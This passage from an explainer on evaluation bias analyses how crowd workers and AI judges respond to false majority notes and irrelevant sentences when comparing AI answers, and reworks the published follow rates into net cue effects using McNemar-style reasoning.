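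The dilution row is based on the assumption that the sentence affects the rater's view of both answers equally. But in Nisbett and colleagues' experiment, the irrelevant facts were about the person participants were judging. A fact about System B might likewise dilute only the rater's opinion of B, making a good answer seem less good and a bad answer less bad. If both answers are good, raters would then move away from System B, the opposite of what we would expect if they looked at it longer.

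Eickhoff's experiments on document relevance only partly fit dilution. Irrelevant facts made his workers less accurate, possibly because they gave the relevant evidence less weight. But marking all of those facts "unknown" cut the share of "relevant" labels from more than half to less than half, and dilution should only move it towards half. Workers seem to have treated the missing facts as a flaw in the documents.

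### A hint from the researcher

One reason people might count an irrelevant fact for or against a document is that somebody chose to display it. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation works because listeners assume speakers are trying to be relevant. If you ask a friend whether a restaurant is good and she replies that the chef has just left, you assume the chef's departure affects the food.

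The psychologist Norbert Schwarz applied this idea to research participants, who usually assume that whatever a researcher shows them is meant to matter. In a 1991 experiment, he and his colleagues gave people a short personality sketch of a man and asked how likely he was to be an engineer. People relied on the sketch less when they believed a computer had put it together at random than when they believed a psychologist had written it. Although the words were the same, people who believed the selection was random had no reason to think anyone considered the details important.

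A crowd worker who reads about System B's taste in fruit can reason in the same way. The requester has provided a question, two answers and one sentence about one of the systems, so the sentence presumably has a purpose, though it is much less clear what that is. One worker might think that the requester is drawing attention to the better system. Another might conclude that System B talks nonsense, since software doesn't eat. A third might suspect an attention check and ignore the sentence.

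Conversational relevance therefore predicts that the sentence will matter to some raters, but not which system will benefit. As with a majority note, opposite reactions could cancel out in the totals.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue more broadly that raters often form preferences on the spot from contextual cues, and that different people interpret the same question differently. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This is good evidence that inconsistent raters can affect results, but it doesn't show why they were inconsistent. Some may have been looking for hints, while others may have been careless or had no opinion.

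### Liking the system

The sentence about fruit also makes System B sound a little like a person. A rater might find this endearing and judge B's answer more kindly, which would be a kind of halo effect. This could happen even if the rater spent no extra time on answer B and didn't think the researcher was offering a hint.

If liking is the cause, the content of the remark should matter. "System B runs on a server in Ohio" names the same system but gives a rater little to like, so it should have no effect. "System B enjoys frightening children" should reduce System B's votes. A rater who finds it unsettling when software claims to have tastes might vote against System B because of the remark about fruit.

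Comparisons of AI answers provide little direct evidence on this point. Koo and colleagues' example sentence both singles out System B and gives it a human taste for fruit, so its effect alone can't show whether raters respond to the mention of System B or to the detail about fruit.

### What raters look at

Several recent studies have recorded where people look or what they read while they judge AI output. They show how closely attention and choice are related, but none tested an irrelevant sentence beside the answers.

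The most precise measurements come from an image study, *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the eyes of 30 people as they each compared 60 pairs of AI-generated images. On average, participants looked at the image they chose for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13 seconds, a split of about 52 to 48. This is much more even than the 60 to 40 split in the worked example. With the snack values, a 52% share of the looking time would raise an equally good option's chance of being chosen from 50% to only about 52%.

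Participants divided their gaze about evenly between the images until roughly the last second before they pressed a key. By the time they pressed it, they were looking at their chosen image about 80% of the time. The image they looked at first didn't predict their choice, so a detail that catches only the first glance may have little effect, at least for images. The late shift is harder to interpret, since people may look at an image because they are about to choose it.

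In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on the screen so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. They recruited 300 crowd workers, and three different workers judged each of 1,000 pairs of answers. Workers went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases and to the rejected answer in 25.4%. Among those who reread anything, 74.0% returned to their chosen answer last, which de Langis and colleagues suggest may be a final check before submitting. If so, workers did at least some of the extra reading because they had already chosen that answer.

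In one of their examples, a user asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties, and one answer claimed that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The worker spent a long time looking at those words and chose that answer. A single case can't show that the claim caused the choice, but in cases like this, looking longer at a conspicuous mistake could make a worker more likely to choose the answer that contains it.

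Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams and mouse movements to follow 59 crowd workers as they questioned chatbots about topics of their choice and made 695 side-by-side comparisons. A program that used the workers' reading behaviour predicted their choices with 64% accuracy, compared with about 55% for programs that used only the text. Workers tended to prefer an answer if they had read further into it. The 64% may be slightly too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the most useful measurements from the full dataset before testing the program on parts of it. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

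Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *OASST-ETC Dataset*. They tracked the eyes of 24 people who read two answers one after the other, and found that rejected answers received more reading time per word. However, "rejected" referred to the verdicts of the volunteers who had originally rated the answers, and the participants agreed with those verdicts in only 58% of trials. The preferred answers were also longer, so the rejected answers didn't necessarily receive more reading time in total.

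No published study appears to fit the attentional drift-diffusion model to people comparing written AI answers. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies a drift-diffusion model to such comparisons, but it uses how long raters take to decide, not where they look. The value of θ for this task is therefore unknown. It could be quite different from 0.3, because a snack stays recognisable at a glance, whereas a rater has to remember one answer while reading the other.

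*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reward models that take gaze data as an input along with the text. If developers train such models on raters' gaze, a detail that draws the eye could affect training even when it doesn't change anyone's vote.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could test these explanations by changing the remark. The table lists what each explanation predicts for a pair of reasonably good answers, assuming that dilution affects both answers equally.

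| What raters see | Longer looks | Dilution | Conversational relevance | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dull remark about System B | Towards B, if raters return to its answer | Closer to an even split | Either direction | No shift |
| An unflattering but irrelevant remark about System B | Towards B, if raters return to its answer | Closer to an even split | Probably away from B | Away from B |
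| The same remark about both systems | No shift | Closer to an even split | Little or no shift | No shift |
| A notice that a computer adds remarks at random | No change in the effect | Possibly a weaker effect | A much weaker effect | No change in the effect |

An unflattering remark is especially useful because it draws attention to System B while giving raters a reason to dislike it. If System B gains votes anyway, liking can't be the explanation. If it loses votes, raters may have disliked the system or taken the remark as a warning. The notice about random remarks would help separate these two explanations, because raters who know that nobody chose the remark have no reason to read it as a warning but would find the system just as unpleasant. The notice might also reduce dilution, which some psychologists, including Philip Tetlock, have argued arises partly because people assume that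 everything on the page is relevant.

Measuring reading time would more directly test whether longer looks explain the effect. If they do, raters should spend more time on the answer from whichever system the remark names. But that finding would not be enough, since a rater who has come to prefer an answer for some other reason may reread it before voting.

A better experiment would show the remark first, then display each answer alone for the same fixed time and ask for the vote immediately afterwards. If raters still favoured the named system, extra time on its answer couldn't be the reason. In a second version, researchers could leave out the remark and randomly choose one answer to stay on the screen longer. That would show whether extra time alone wins votes. Including some pairs of bad answers would test whether extra time can also lose votes.

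## What happened when crowd workers compared AI answers beside these cues?

Koo and colleagues tested both the false majority note and the irrelevant sentence on crowd workers. Each worker saw every pair of answers twice, with the cue attached to a different answer each time. On average, workers chose the supposed majority's favourite both times in 47% of pairs. They chose the system named in the irrelevant sentence both times in 35% of pairs. Someone choosing at random would produce either result in 25% of pairs.

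The majority note therefore seems to have changed many choices, and the remark about fruit seems to have changed fewer. But the 25% is a less helpful comparison than it looks, and the workers' situation was unusual in ways that could have reduced the cues' influence.

### How the experiments worked

The answers came from AI models from 2023, such as GPT-4, ChatGPT and Alpaca. Each model answered 50 questions, half from ELI5, a collection of Reddit threads where people ask for simple explanations, and half from StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning. The Sartre question is typical of StrategyQA, since anyone who knows when he and Elizabeth I lived can work out the answer. Each answer could have at most 128 tokens (word fragments), or about 100 words.

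Fifteen models produce 105 possible pairs of answers per question, or 5,250 pairs in all. Koo and colleagues could not ask people to judge every pair, so they picked 25 questions at random and drew 15 pairs of answers for each. Three workers judged each set of 15 pairs, and each worker judged every pair in the set twice, on a total of 30 screens.

| | Number in each experiment |
|---|---|
| Questions | 25 |
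| Different pairs of answers (15 per question) | 375 |
| Screens (each pair shown twice) | 750 |
| Workers (three per question) | 75 |
| Votes | 2,250 |

One experiment tested the majority note, another tested the irrelevant sentence, and a third tested whether workers favoured an answer because of its position. Koo and colleagues reused the votes from the third experiment to check whether workers had a preference about length. The workers lived in English-speaking countries such as the United States and Australia, and all had long records of approved work.

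Both cue experiments showed the answers side by side in the same positions, and only the sentence beneath them changed. In one experiment, the word "Note:" introduced the sentence "85% of people believe that System A is better". In the other, "System B likes to eat apples and oranges" appeared between the answers and the voting buttons without an introduction.

The position experiment hid both answers, and workers had to double-click one button to reveal System A's answer and then another to reveal System B's. In the cue experiments, workers could vote after reading only the sentence underneath. Because of this difference, the position experiment doesn't cleanly show how the same task would have gone without a cue.

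For the AI models, Koo and colleagues wrote three more irrelevant sentences. In these, the system could do a 60-second handstand, played a lot of soccer and basketball, or had been around Europe twice. Like the sentence about fruit, they all make the system sound human without making it sound unpleasant.

All thirty screens in a worker's batch concerned the same question. The fifteen pairs used only about fifteen different answers, so a typical answer appeared in two pairs and on four screens. Workers probably began to recognise the answers, and some may have repeated their earlier choices whatever the note said.

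An attentive worker could also have seen a note on one screen that 85% of people preferred System A, and a note on another that 85% preferred System B, for the same answers. Koo and colleagues don't report how far apart the two screens appeared. A worker who noticed the contradiction would have had good reason to distrust every later note, so a single believable note might be more persuasive than these were.

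### What counts as following the cue

Koo and colleagues divided each worker's number of "biased" pairs by 15 to get a score, then averaged the scores. To see what a biased pair is, suppose the cue appears first on answer A and then on answer B. There are four possible results.

| Vote with the cue on A | Vote with the cue on B | What the worker did |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Chose the cued answer both times |
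| B | A | Chose the uncued answer both times |
| A | A | Chose answer A both times |
| B | B | Chose answer B both times |

The follow rate is the share of pairs in the first row. A worker who clicks at random produces each row a quarter of the time, which matches the random baseline of 0.25 that Koo and colleagues use. The baseline would have been 0.5 if they had counted either single votes for the cued answer or every pair in which the worker changed sides.

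They do not spell out this rule for the cue experiments. They write that an evaluator is influenced if it chooses the system named in the statistic, which could describe a single vote. Their rule for position is clearer, since it requires the evaluator to pick the first answer in both arrangements. Further support comes from Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, who ran the same benchmark on two AI models in a manner they describe as consistent with the original. They give the rule as a formula, which in the notation used here is

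follow rate = P(vote for A when the cue is on A, and vote for B when the cue is on B)

Reading the workers' scores as follow rates is therefore a well-supported inference, and it makes a large difference to the result. If 0.47 were instead the share of single votes for the cued answer, workers would have picked the majority's supposed favourite slightly less often than the other answer, and there would be no sign of a bandwagon effect.

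The 25% baseline is the score expected from a rater who chooses at random without reading the answers, although Koo and colleagues describe it as roughly what they would expect from an unbiased evaluator. A rater who always has a preference and ignores the cue would score zero, which is the standard that Sumita and colleagues use. A worker who has firm views on 12 of the 15 pairs but follows the note on all three close calls would score 20%, which is below the random baseline despite the note's influence.

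### The workers' results

Each score below is an average across the 75 workers in the experiment.

| What Koo and colleagues tested | Average score | Score from random clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Majority note | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Position of the answer | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Length of the answer | 0.52 | 0.50 |

In a typical batch of 15 pairs, a worker followed the majority note about seven times and the irrelevant sentence about five times. The position score of 0.20 means that the average worker chose the same side of the screen in about three pairs, regardless of which answer was there. Koo and colleagues calculated separate scores for always choosing the first answer and always choosing the last, and 0.20 is the higher of the two.

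The length score is the share of choices that went to longer or to shorter answers, whichever was greater. The workers scored 0.52, so they chose longer and shorter answers almost equally often, although length could still have mattered a great deal in some cases.

Because Koo and colleagues report only averages, we don't know how much workers differed. An average of 47% could mean that most workers followed about half of the notes. It could also mean that three in ten followed every note and the rest followed them no more often than someone clicking at random would. Removing those suggestible workers would solve the second problem but not the first. Koo and colleagues also don't report how often workers chose the uncued answer both times, which we would need to know to work out how much of the 47% is just guessing.

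Both cues name one system, so the irrelevant sentence serves as a rough control for the majority note. Workers followed the note 12 percentage points more often than the irrelevant sentence, which suggests that the claim about other people's opinions had an effect beyond that of naming a system. This evidence is weak, however, because the cues were tested in separate experiments and the word "Note:" may have made the majority claim look more official.

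Koo and colleagues also checked how well the three workers in a group agreed. For each worker, they ranked the models' answers by how often the worker had chosen them, then compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap. This measure takes the share of items that the lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, and averages these shares, giving more weight to the earlier ones. About 86% of the weight falls on the first five places. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

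Average agreement was 0.39 in the position experiment, 0.50 with the majority note and 0.43 with the irrelevant sentence. Koo and colleagues call this modest. The agreement is even weaker than the scores suggest, because random rankings of the same 13 answers would overlap enough to score about 0.31 on average with these weights.

The higher agreement with the majority note doesn't mean workers followed the same notes. The note appears once beside each answer in a pair, so a worker who always follows it gives each answer one vote. Every answer then wins half of its comparisons, which leaves no meaningful ranking to compare.

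The paper's abstract reports 44% agreement between people and AI models, which comes from a separate study without cues. In that study, six other workers each ranked 13 answers per question for all 50 questions. Their rankings had an average overlap of 0.54 with one another and 0.44 with the models' rankings.

### How the workers compared with AI models

Koo and colleagues were mainly interested in AI models as evaluators, because developers increasingly use one model to judge the answers of others. They gave the same kinds of test to 16 models and concluded that people were less biased on average. Their table of human results compares people with only one model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, an open model from 2023. Vicuna followed the majority note in 81% of pairs and the irrelevant sentence in 78%. The workers compare much less favorably with other models.

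| Evaluator | Majority note | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Alpaca 13B | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 16 models | 0.57 | 0.33 |

The claim that people are less biased holds on average for the majority note, where 11 of the 16 models had a higher follow rate than the workers. It does not hold for the irrelevant sentence, where nine models had a lower follow rate than the workers and the average across all 16 was about the same as the workers'.

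Some models often failed to give a usable verdict, which could have lowered their scores. Leaving out those that gave usable verdicts less than 80% of the time changes the averages only to 0.68 for the majority note and 0.34 for the irrelevant sentence. The comparison with Vicuna depends on the version, since the larger, 33-billion-parameter Vicuna followed the irrelevant sentence in only 26% of pairs, less often than the workers did.

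When Sumita and colleagues ran the tests again, with majorities such as 80%, GPT-4 followed the note in 21.4% of pairs, so its earlier perfect scores are less reliable than they appear. GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT, followed it in 52.4%, well below the 86% that Koo and colleagues had found for ChatGPT. Different model versions or percentages may explain the gap. In both studies, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT, and better than the crowd workers.

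In the second set of results, the models almost never followed the irrelevant sentence, with follow rates of 0.1% for GPT-3.5 and 0.7% for GPT-4. However, 29% of GPT-3.5's replies did not use the required format. Sumita and colleagues attribute this to distraction, which fits the original definition of attentional bias. When they accepted any reply that clearly named a winner, GPT-3.5's follow rate was still only 0.4%. The sentence may have interfered with how the model wrote its verdict without leading it to choose the system that likes fruit.

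Any comparison between these workers and AI models is also uneven because the workers could remember earlier screens. They could recognise a repeated answer or notice that two notes contradicted each other, whereas a model judges each screen without access to the others. To make the comparison fair, researchers would have to show each worker only one version of a pair, or give the model all thirty screens in a single conversation.

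### When nobody prefers the answer

If an evaluator treats the majority note as evidence, the size of the majority should matter. Koo and colleagues checked this with eight models by changing the note to read that 0% of people preferred the named system. A sensible evaluator that believed the note would avoid that system. The table also repeats each model's follow rate for the irrelevant sentence.

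| Model | 85% prefer it | 0% prefer it | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Cohere | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| WizardLM | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Baize | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Alpaca | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| InstructGPT | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Vicuna | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

ChatGPT and Cohere never chose the named system both times when the note said that nobody preferred it, so the number clearly affected their choices. Vicuna chose the named system almost as often with that note as with one saying that a majority preferred it. Koo and colleagues suggest that Vicuna responded to the phrase about people believing a system is better rather than to the percentage.

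For every model except Alpaca, the follow rates with 0% and with the irrelevant sentence were fairly close (see the last column). Vicuna scored 0.79 and 0.78, and InstructGPT 0.56 and 0.54. A simpler explanation may be that these models favoured whichever system the extra sentence named, almost regardless of what it said. If so, much of Vicuna's apparent bandwagon effect is an attentional bias.

Koo and colleagues tested the 0% note only on AI models. Most people would presumably understand that 0% is not a recommendation, but a worker hurrying through thirty screens might notice only the system's name. Researchers could find out how many workers read the number by showing them the 0% note.

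The wording of the instructions also matters. Sumita and colleagues borrowed two methods that other researchers had developed to reduce bias among crowd workers. One tells the evaluator to answer as most people would. This raised GPT-3.5's follow rate for the majority note from 52% to 96%, presumably because the note appeared to supply what the instruction asked for. The other method, which warns the evaluator about the bias by name, reduced the follow rate to 26% for GPT-3.5 and from 21% to 14% for GPT-4. Asking for a reason with the verdict also helped, but less.

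### Verdicts that change without a cue

An evaluator may change its verdict when it sees a pair of answers again, even if nothing has changed. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, measured how often this happened with six AI judges. Each judge compared a pair of answers, then compared the same pair twice more, once with a cue and once without. The irrelevant sentences resembled the one about fruit. One said that the answer "loves eating pasta, especially with homemade tomato sauce". The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

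| AI judge | No cue | Irrelevant sentence | Majority note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5 | 87.8 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 79.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6 | 72.9 | 63.8 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4 | 78.5 | 71.0 |
| ChatGPT | 90.6 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

Between 7% and 15% of verdicts changed with no cue. With the pasta cue, 12% of Claude 3.5's verdicts changed, but about 8% would have changed without it. The majority note had a much larger effect on Claude 3.5, with 39% of its verdicts changing. The results for the majority note come from 150 pairs and the others from 439, so small differences between the last two columns mean little. Ye and colleagues also found that varying the percentage in the note made little difference to most judges.

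ChatGPT's results seem to conflict with its earlier ones. It followed the irrelevant sentence in only 6% of pairs in the tests by Koo and colleagues, but a similar sentence changed 29% of its verdicts in the tests by Ye and colleagues, compared with 9% without a cue. The questions, the measures and possibly the model version were different. The 6% follow rate includes only movement towards the named system, whereas the 29% includes changes in either direction.

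Some of those changes probably went against the named system. Ye and colleagues found that irrelevant material disrupted verdicts more when it concerned the better answer. If a judge first chose that answer and then changed the verdict, the judge voted against the system that the sentence described. We would expect this if the sentence diluted the judge's good opinion of that answer.

Crowd workers, too, could have voted against System B because of the remark. Those votes would not count towards the 35%, so the follow rate alone may miss part of the remark's influence.

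### Majority messages and models of 2025 and 2026

Later tests have used stronger social pressure than a note beneath two answers. In *Who Has the Final Say?*, Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between two applicants for an airline pilot job, then told it that other members of its group disagreed. It switched in 99.9% of runs when eight others disagreed and in 40.2% when one did, but in only about 1% when it was given no other opinions. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether a room should have an apple or a banana in it, a question with no right answer. GPT-5.1 conformed about as much when its vote was public as when it was anonymous, but much more when told that the vote would affect its later evaluation. It and four other models also conformed more when told that the other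 voters had seen the room. Newer models can therefore respond to both normative and informational pressure, although these results don't show how often they would follow a one-line note about two AI answers.

The effect also varies widely between models. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) told six open models that their peers considered harmless material unsafe, and the average false alarm rate rose from 56.5% to 87.5%. Commercial models differed greatly from one another. The effect of irrelevant text varies between models too. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, emotional but irrelevant stories before moral questions. Unpleasant stories made one small Llama model over 30% less likely on average to choose the moral action in clear-cut cases, but often had no significant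 effect on GPT-4.1.

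## How much of the measured figure is caused by the cue?

In some pairs, workers probably picked the cued answer both times by guessing. A worker who guesses is equally likely to pick the uncued answer both times, and the share of pairs with that result is the oppose rate. Subtracting the oppose rate from the follow rate removes the effect of guessing and leaves the net cue effect.

Koo and colleagues didn't publish the workers' oppose rates, so the exact net effects are unknown, but the follow rates set limits on them and a few assumptions narrow the range. The estimates below are calculated from the published rates and don't appear in the paper. They suggest that moving the majority note from one answer to the other changed an answer's share of the votes by roughly 30 to 47 percentage points, and that moving the irrelevant sentence changed it by roughly 13 to 35 points.

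### Why the subtraction works

Let a be the chance that a worker picks answer A when the cue is on A, and b the chance that the worker picks A when the cue is on B. The difference a − b measures the effect of moving the cue from B to A, and is zero if the cue has no influence.

The table divides 100 invented pairs among the four possible outcomes.

| | Picks A when the cue is on B | Picks B when the cue is on B |
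|---|---|---|
| Picks A when the cue is on A | 25 (A both times) | 47 (follows the cue) |
| Picks B when the cue is on A | 10 (opposes the cue) | 18 (B both times) |

With the cue on A, workers picked A in 25 + 47 = 72 pairs. With the cue on B, they picked A in 25 + 10 = 35 pairs. Moving the cue therefore changed A's share by 37 points. The 25 pairs in which workers chose A both times appear in both totals and cancel out, which leaves 47 − 10. In general,

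a − b = (follow rate + share choosing A both times) − (oppose rate + share choosing A both times) = follow rate − oppose rate.

This holds however the two votes are related. A worker might judge the second screen afresh, repeat the first choice from memory, or switch sides for variety. Each habit changes how many pairs fall in each cell of the table, but the difference between the two totals still equals the difference between the follow rate and the oppose rate.

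### What a score of 25% means

Koo and colleagues treated 25%, the figure for a coin-flipper, as the benchmark for an unbiased evaluator. The table adds the oppose rate and net cue effect for the coin-flipper and other kinds of rater.

| Type of rater | Follow rate | Oppose rate | Net cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has firm preferences and ignores the cue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
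| Always changes sides, whatever the cue | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Has firm views on 12 of 15 pairs, follows the cue on the rest | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Always follows the cue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always avoids the cued answer | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first three raters ignore the cue and all have a net effect of zero, yet their follow rates range from 0 to 0.50.

The results for position are easier to interpret, because Koo and colleagues published how often the AI models favoured the first answer and how often they favoured the last. GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first in 17% of pairs and whichever came last in 6%. Both figures are below 25%, but GPT-4 favoured the first answer by 11 points. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, chose the last answer in 24% of pairs, which was not clearly different from random choice in a significance test. But it chose the first answer in only 14% of pairs, so it favoured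 the last by 10 points.

Koo and colleagues used InstructGPT to show that testing only one position is not enough, and added that an evaluator that matches the random baseline in both directions may be guessing. The same reasoning applies to the majority note and the irrelevant sentence, for which they gave only one direction.

The missing direction also makes it harder to interpret the test in which the note said that nobody preferred the named system. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both scored zero, but a model would score zero whether it ignored the note or believed it and always avoided the named system. The note probably led ChatGPT to avoid the named system some of the time, since the 85% note had swayed it so often, but only an oppose rate could confirm this.

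*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) uses a score that counts shifts away from the majority as well as toward it. Twenty language models chose between the same two opinions twice, and were told first that a majority supported one opinion, then that a majority supported the other. A model that sided with the majority both times got a positive score, one that opposed it both times got a negative score, and one that stuck to the same opinion counted as unbiased. The models averaged 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1, while a program that chose at random scored 0.00.

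Malberg and colleagues also averaged the absolute values of the scores across all thirty biases they tested. The random program scored 0.54 on that measure, higher than any of the models, so a high score can reflect noise rather than bias.

### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published the standard test for data of this kind in 1947. It applies whenever each subject gives two yes-or-no results, such as a patient examined before and after treatment. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes the test's null hypothesis as equal chances of a "yes" on the two occasions. In a cue-swap design, a "yes" is a vote for answer A, and the null hypothesis is that a = b.

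The test uses only the subjects whose two results differ. If f is the number of pairs in which the worker followed the cue and o is the number in which the worker opposed it, the test statistic is

z = (f − o)/√(f + o)

If the cue has no effect, each pair in which the vote changed is equally likely to be a follow or an oppose, and z should usually lie between −2 and 2.

Fagerland and colleagues work through an example from a study of 21 children who had stem cell transplants. Seven children developed oversensitive airways after the transplant, one child who had them before no longer did, and the other thirteen stayed the same. These counts give z = (7 − 1)/√8 = 2.12 and a p-value of 0.034.

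The average worker followed the majority note in about seven of fifteen pairs, or 47%. If that worker opposed the note in one pair and made the same choice both times in the other seven, z would be 2.12, which is fairly good evidence that the note influenced the worker. If the worker instead opposed it in seven pairs, the follow rate would still be 47%, but z would be zero and there would be no evidence of influence.

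With so few changed votes, whether the result counts as significant depends on the test used. For the children, an exact version of the test gives p = 0.070, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives p = 0.039. They checked it in 9,595 scenarios with no real effect, and its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%. The exact test was so conservative that it often missed real effects.

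### The possible range

The four outcomes must add up to 100%. If workers followed the majority note in 47% of pairs, they could have opposed it in between 0% and 53%. The net effect therefore lies between 0.47 − 0.53 = −0.06 and 0.47. For the irrelevant sentence, the same calculation gives a range from −0.30 to 0.35. Both ranges include zero, so strictly speaking, the published figures are compatible with no effect from either cue.

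This problem is much smaller for evaluators with high scores. ChatGPT followed the majority note in 86% of pairs, so it opposed the note in at most 14%, and the net effect is at least 0.72. A follow rate above 50% guarantees a positive net effect, but the workers' rate was slightly below that, at 47%.

The lower ends of the workers' ranges are hard to believe, though. To reach −0.06, workers would have to change sides on every pair and go against the note slightly more often than with it. More realistic assumptions give a narrower range.

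Suppose first that all pairs are alike, a worker picks the cued answer with the same probability p wherever the cue is, and the first vote doesn't influence the second. The worker follows the cue both times with probability p² and opposes it both times with probability (1 − p)². For the majority note, p² = 0.47, so p is about 0.69. The oppose rate would be about 0.10, leaving a net effect of about 0.37. For the irrelevant sentence, p is about 0.59 and the net effect is about 0.18.

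Some real pairs put a good answer beside a very poor one, and a note is unlikely to change the result. Suppose that 40% of pairs have such a firm winner. All of the follows must then come from the other 60%, so workers followed the majority note in 0.47/0.60 = 78% of the pairs that were open to influence. The same method gives p = 0.89 and a net effect of 0.77 for those pairs, or 0.6 × 0.77 = 0.46 across all pairs. The corresponding figure for the irrelevant sentence is 0.32. The estimates rise because workers never follow the note by chance in pairs with a firm winner, so chance accounts for less of the 47%.

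Workers may also differ in how often they follow the cue. If 22 of the 75 workers followed every majority note and the other 53 flipped coins, the average follow rate would be exactly 0.47, and the net effect would be 22/75, or 0.29. For the irrelevant sentence, the published 0.35 would result if ten workers always followed it and 65 flipped coins, with a net effect of 0.13. These net effects are the lowest possible if the first vote doesn't influence the second and the cue never makes anyone less likely to choose the answer it is attached to.

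| Assumption | Majority note: oppose rate | Majority note: net effect | Irrelevant sentence: oppose rate | Irrelevant sentence: net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers never make the same choice twice | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.65 | −0.30 |
| Some workers always follow, the rest flip coins | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| All pairs and workers are alike | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 40% of pairs have a firm winner | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
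| Workers never oppose the cue | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.35 |

A net effect of 0.37 means that when two answers are equally good, the one with the majority note gets about 69% of the votes. If the note is moved to the other answer, that share falls to about 31%. The net effect is the difference between these two shares, so it is twice the roughly 19 points that the note adds to an even split.

The estimates depend most on the assumption that no worker rejects an answer because it was cued. If enough workers did, the net effect could be below 0.29 or 0.13.

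### A rough check on the noise

The position experiment gives some indication of how inconsistent workers are when there is no cue. In 20% of pairs, they chose the same side of the screen after the answers were swapped, so they had changed their minds about which answer was better.

The 20% covers only the side that workers favoured more. The figure for the other side is between 0 and 20%, so workers changed their preferred answer in 20% to 40% of pairs in total. If they were equally inconsistent in the cue experiments, and the changes split evenly by chance, they would have followed an ineffective cue in 10% to 20% of pairs and opposed it equally often. An effective cue should not increase opposition unless it repels some workers. On this reasoning, the net effect is at least 0.47 − 0.20 = 0.27 for the majority note and 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 for the irrelevant sentence, close to the lower estimates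 in the table.

The position results also make the 40% assumption look reasonable. If workers always made the same choice on pairs with a firm winner and chose at random on the rest, they would change their minds on half of the rest. If they changed their minds on 20% to 40% of all pairs, then 20% to 60% of pairs would have a firm winner.

However, the position experiment is an imperfect control, because workers there had to open the answers one at a time instead of seeing them side by side. Workers in the cue experiments could have been less consistent than these workers if opening the answers encouraged people to read them, or more consistent if it made the answers harder to compare.

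A preference for one side of the screen also raises the figure for position but reduces the number of changed votes in the cue experiments. A worker who always clicks the left-hand button scores 100% for position, since the answers trade places. In the cue experiments the answers stayed where they were, so the same worker would choose the same answer both times and neither follow nor oppose any cue. Some of the 20% may therefore reflect this habit.

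### How much the result could vary by chance

Even in a perfectly designed experiment, the follow rate would vary slightly with a different group of workers. In each experiment, 75 workers judged 15 pairs each, giving 1,125 results. If these were all independent, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about ±0.03. But a worker who follows one note is more likely to follow the next, so the results are not independent and the real margin is wider.

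The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of results per worker and r is the correlation between two results from the same worker. Koo and colleagues don't report r. If it is 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8, and the 1,125 results are worth about 296 independent ones. The margin for the majority note is then

1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 × 3.8/1125) ≈ 0.06

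The same calculation gives about 0.05 for the irrelevant sentence. At the extreme, if every worker followed all of the cues or none, r would be 1 and both margins would be about 0.11.

If r = 0.2 and all pairs are alike, the estimated net effect ranges from about 0.29 to 0.45 for the majority note and from about 0.09 to 0.27 for the irrelevant sentence. Uncertainty about the oppose rate therefore matters at least as much as sampling error.

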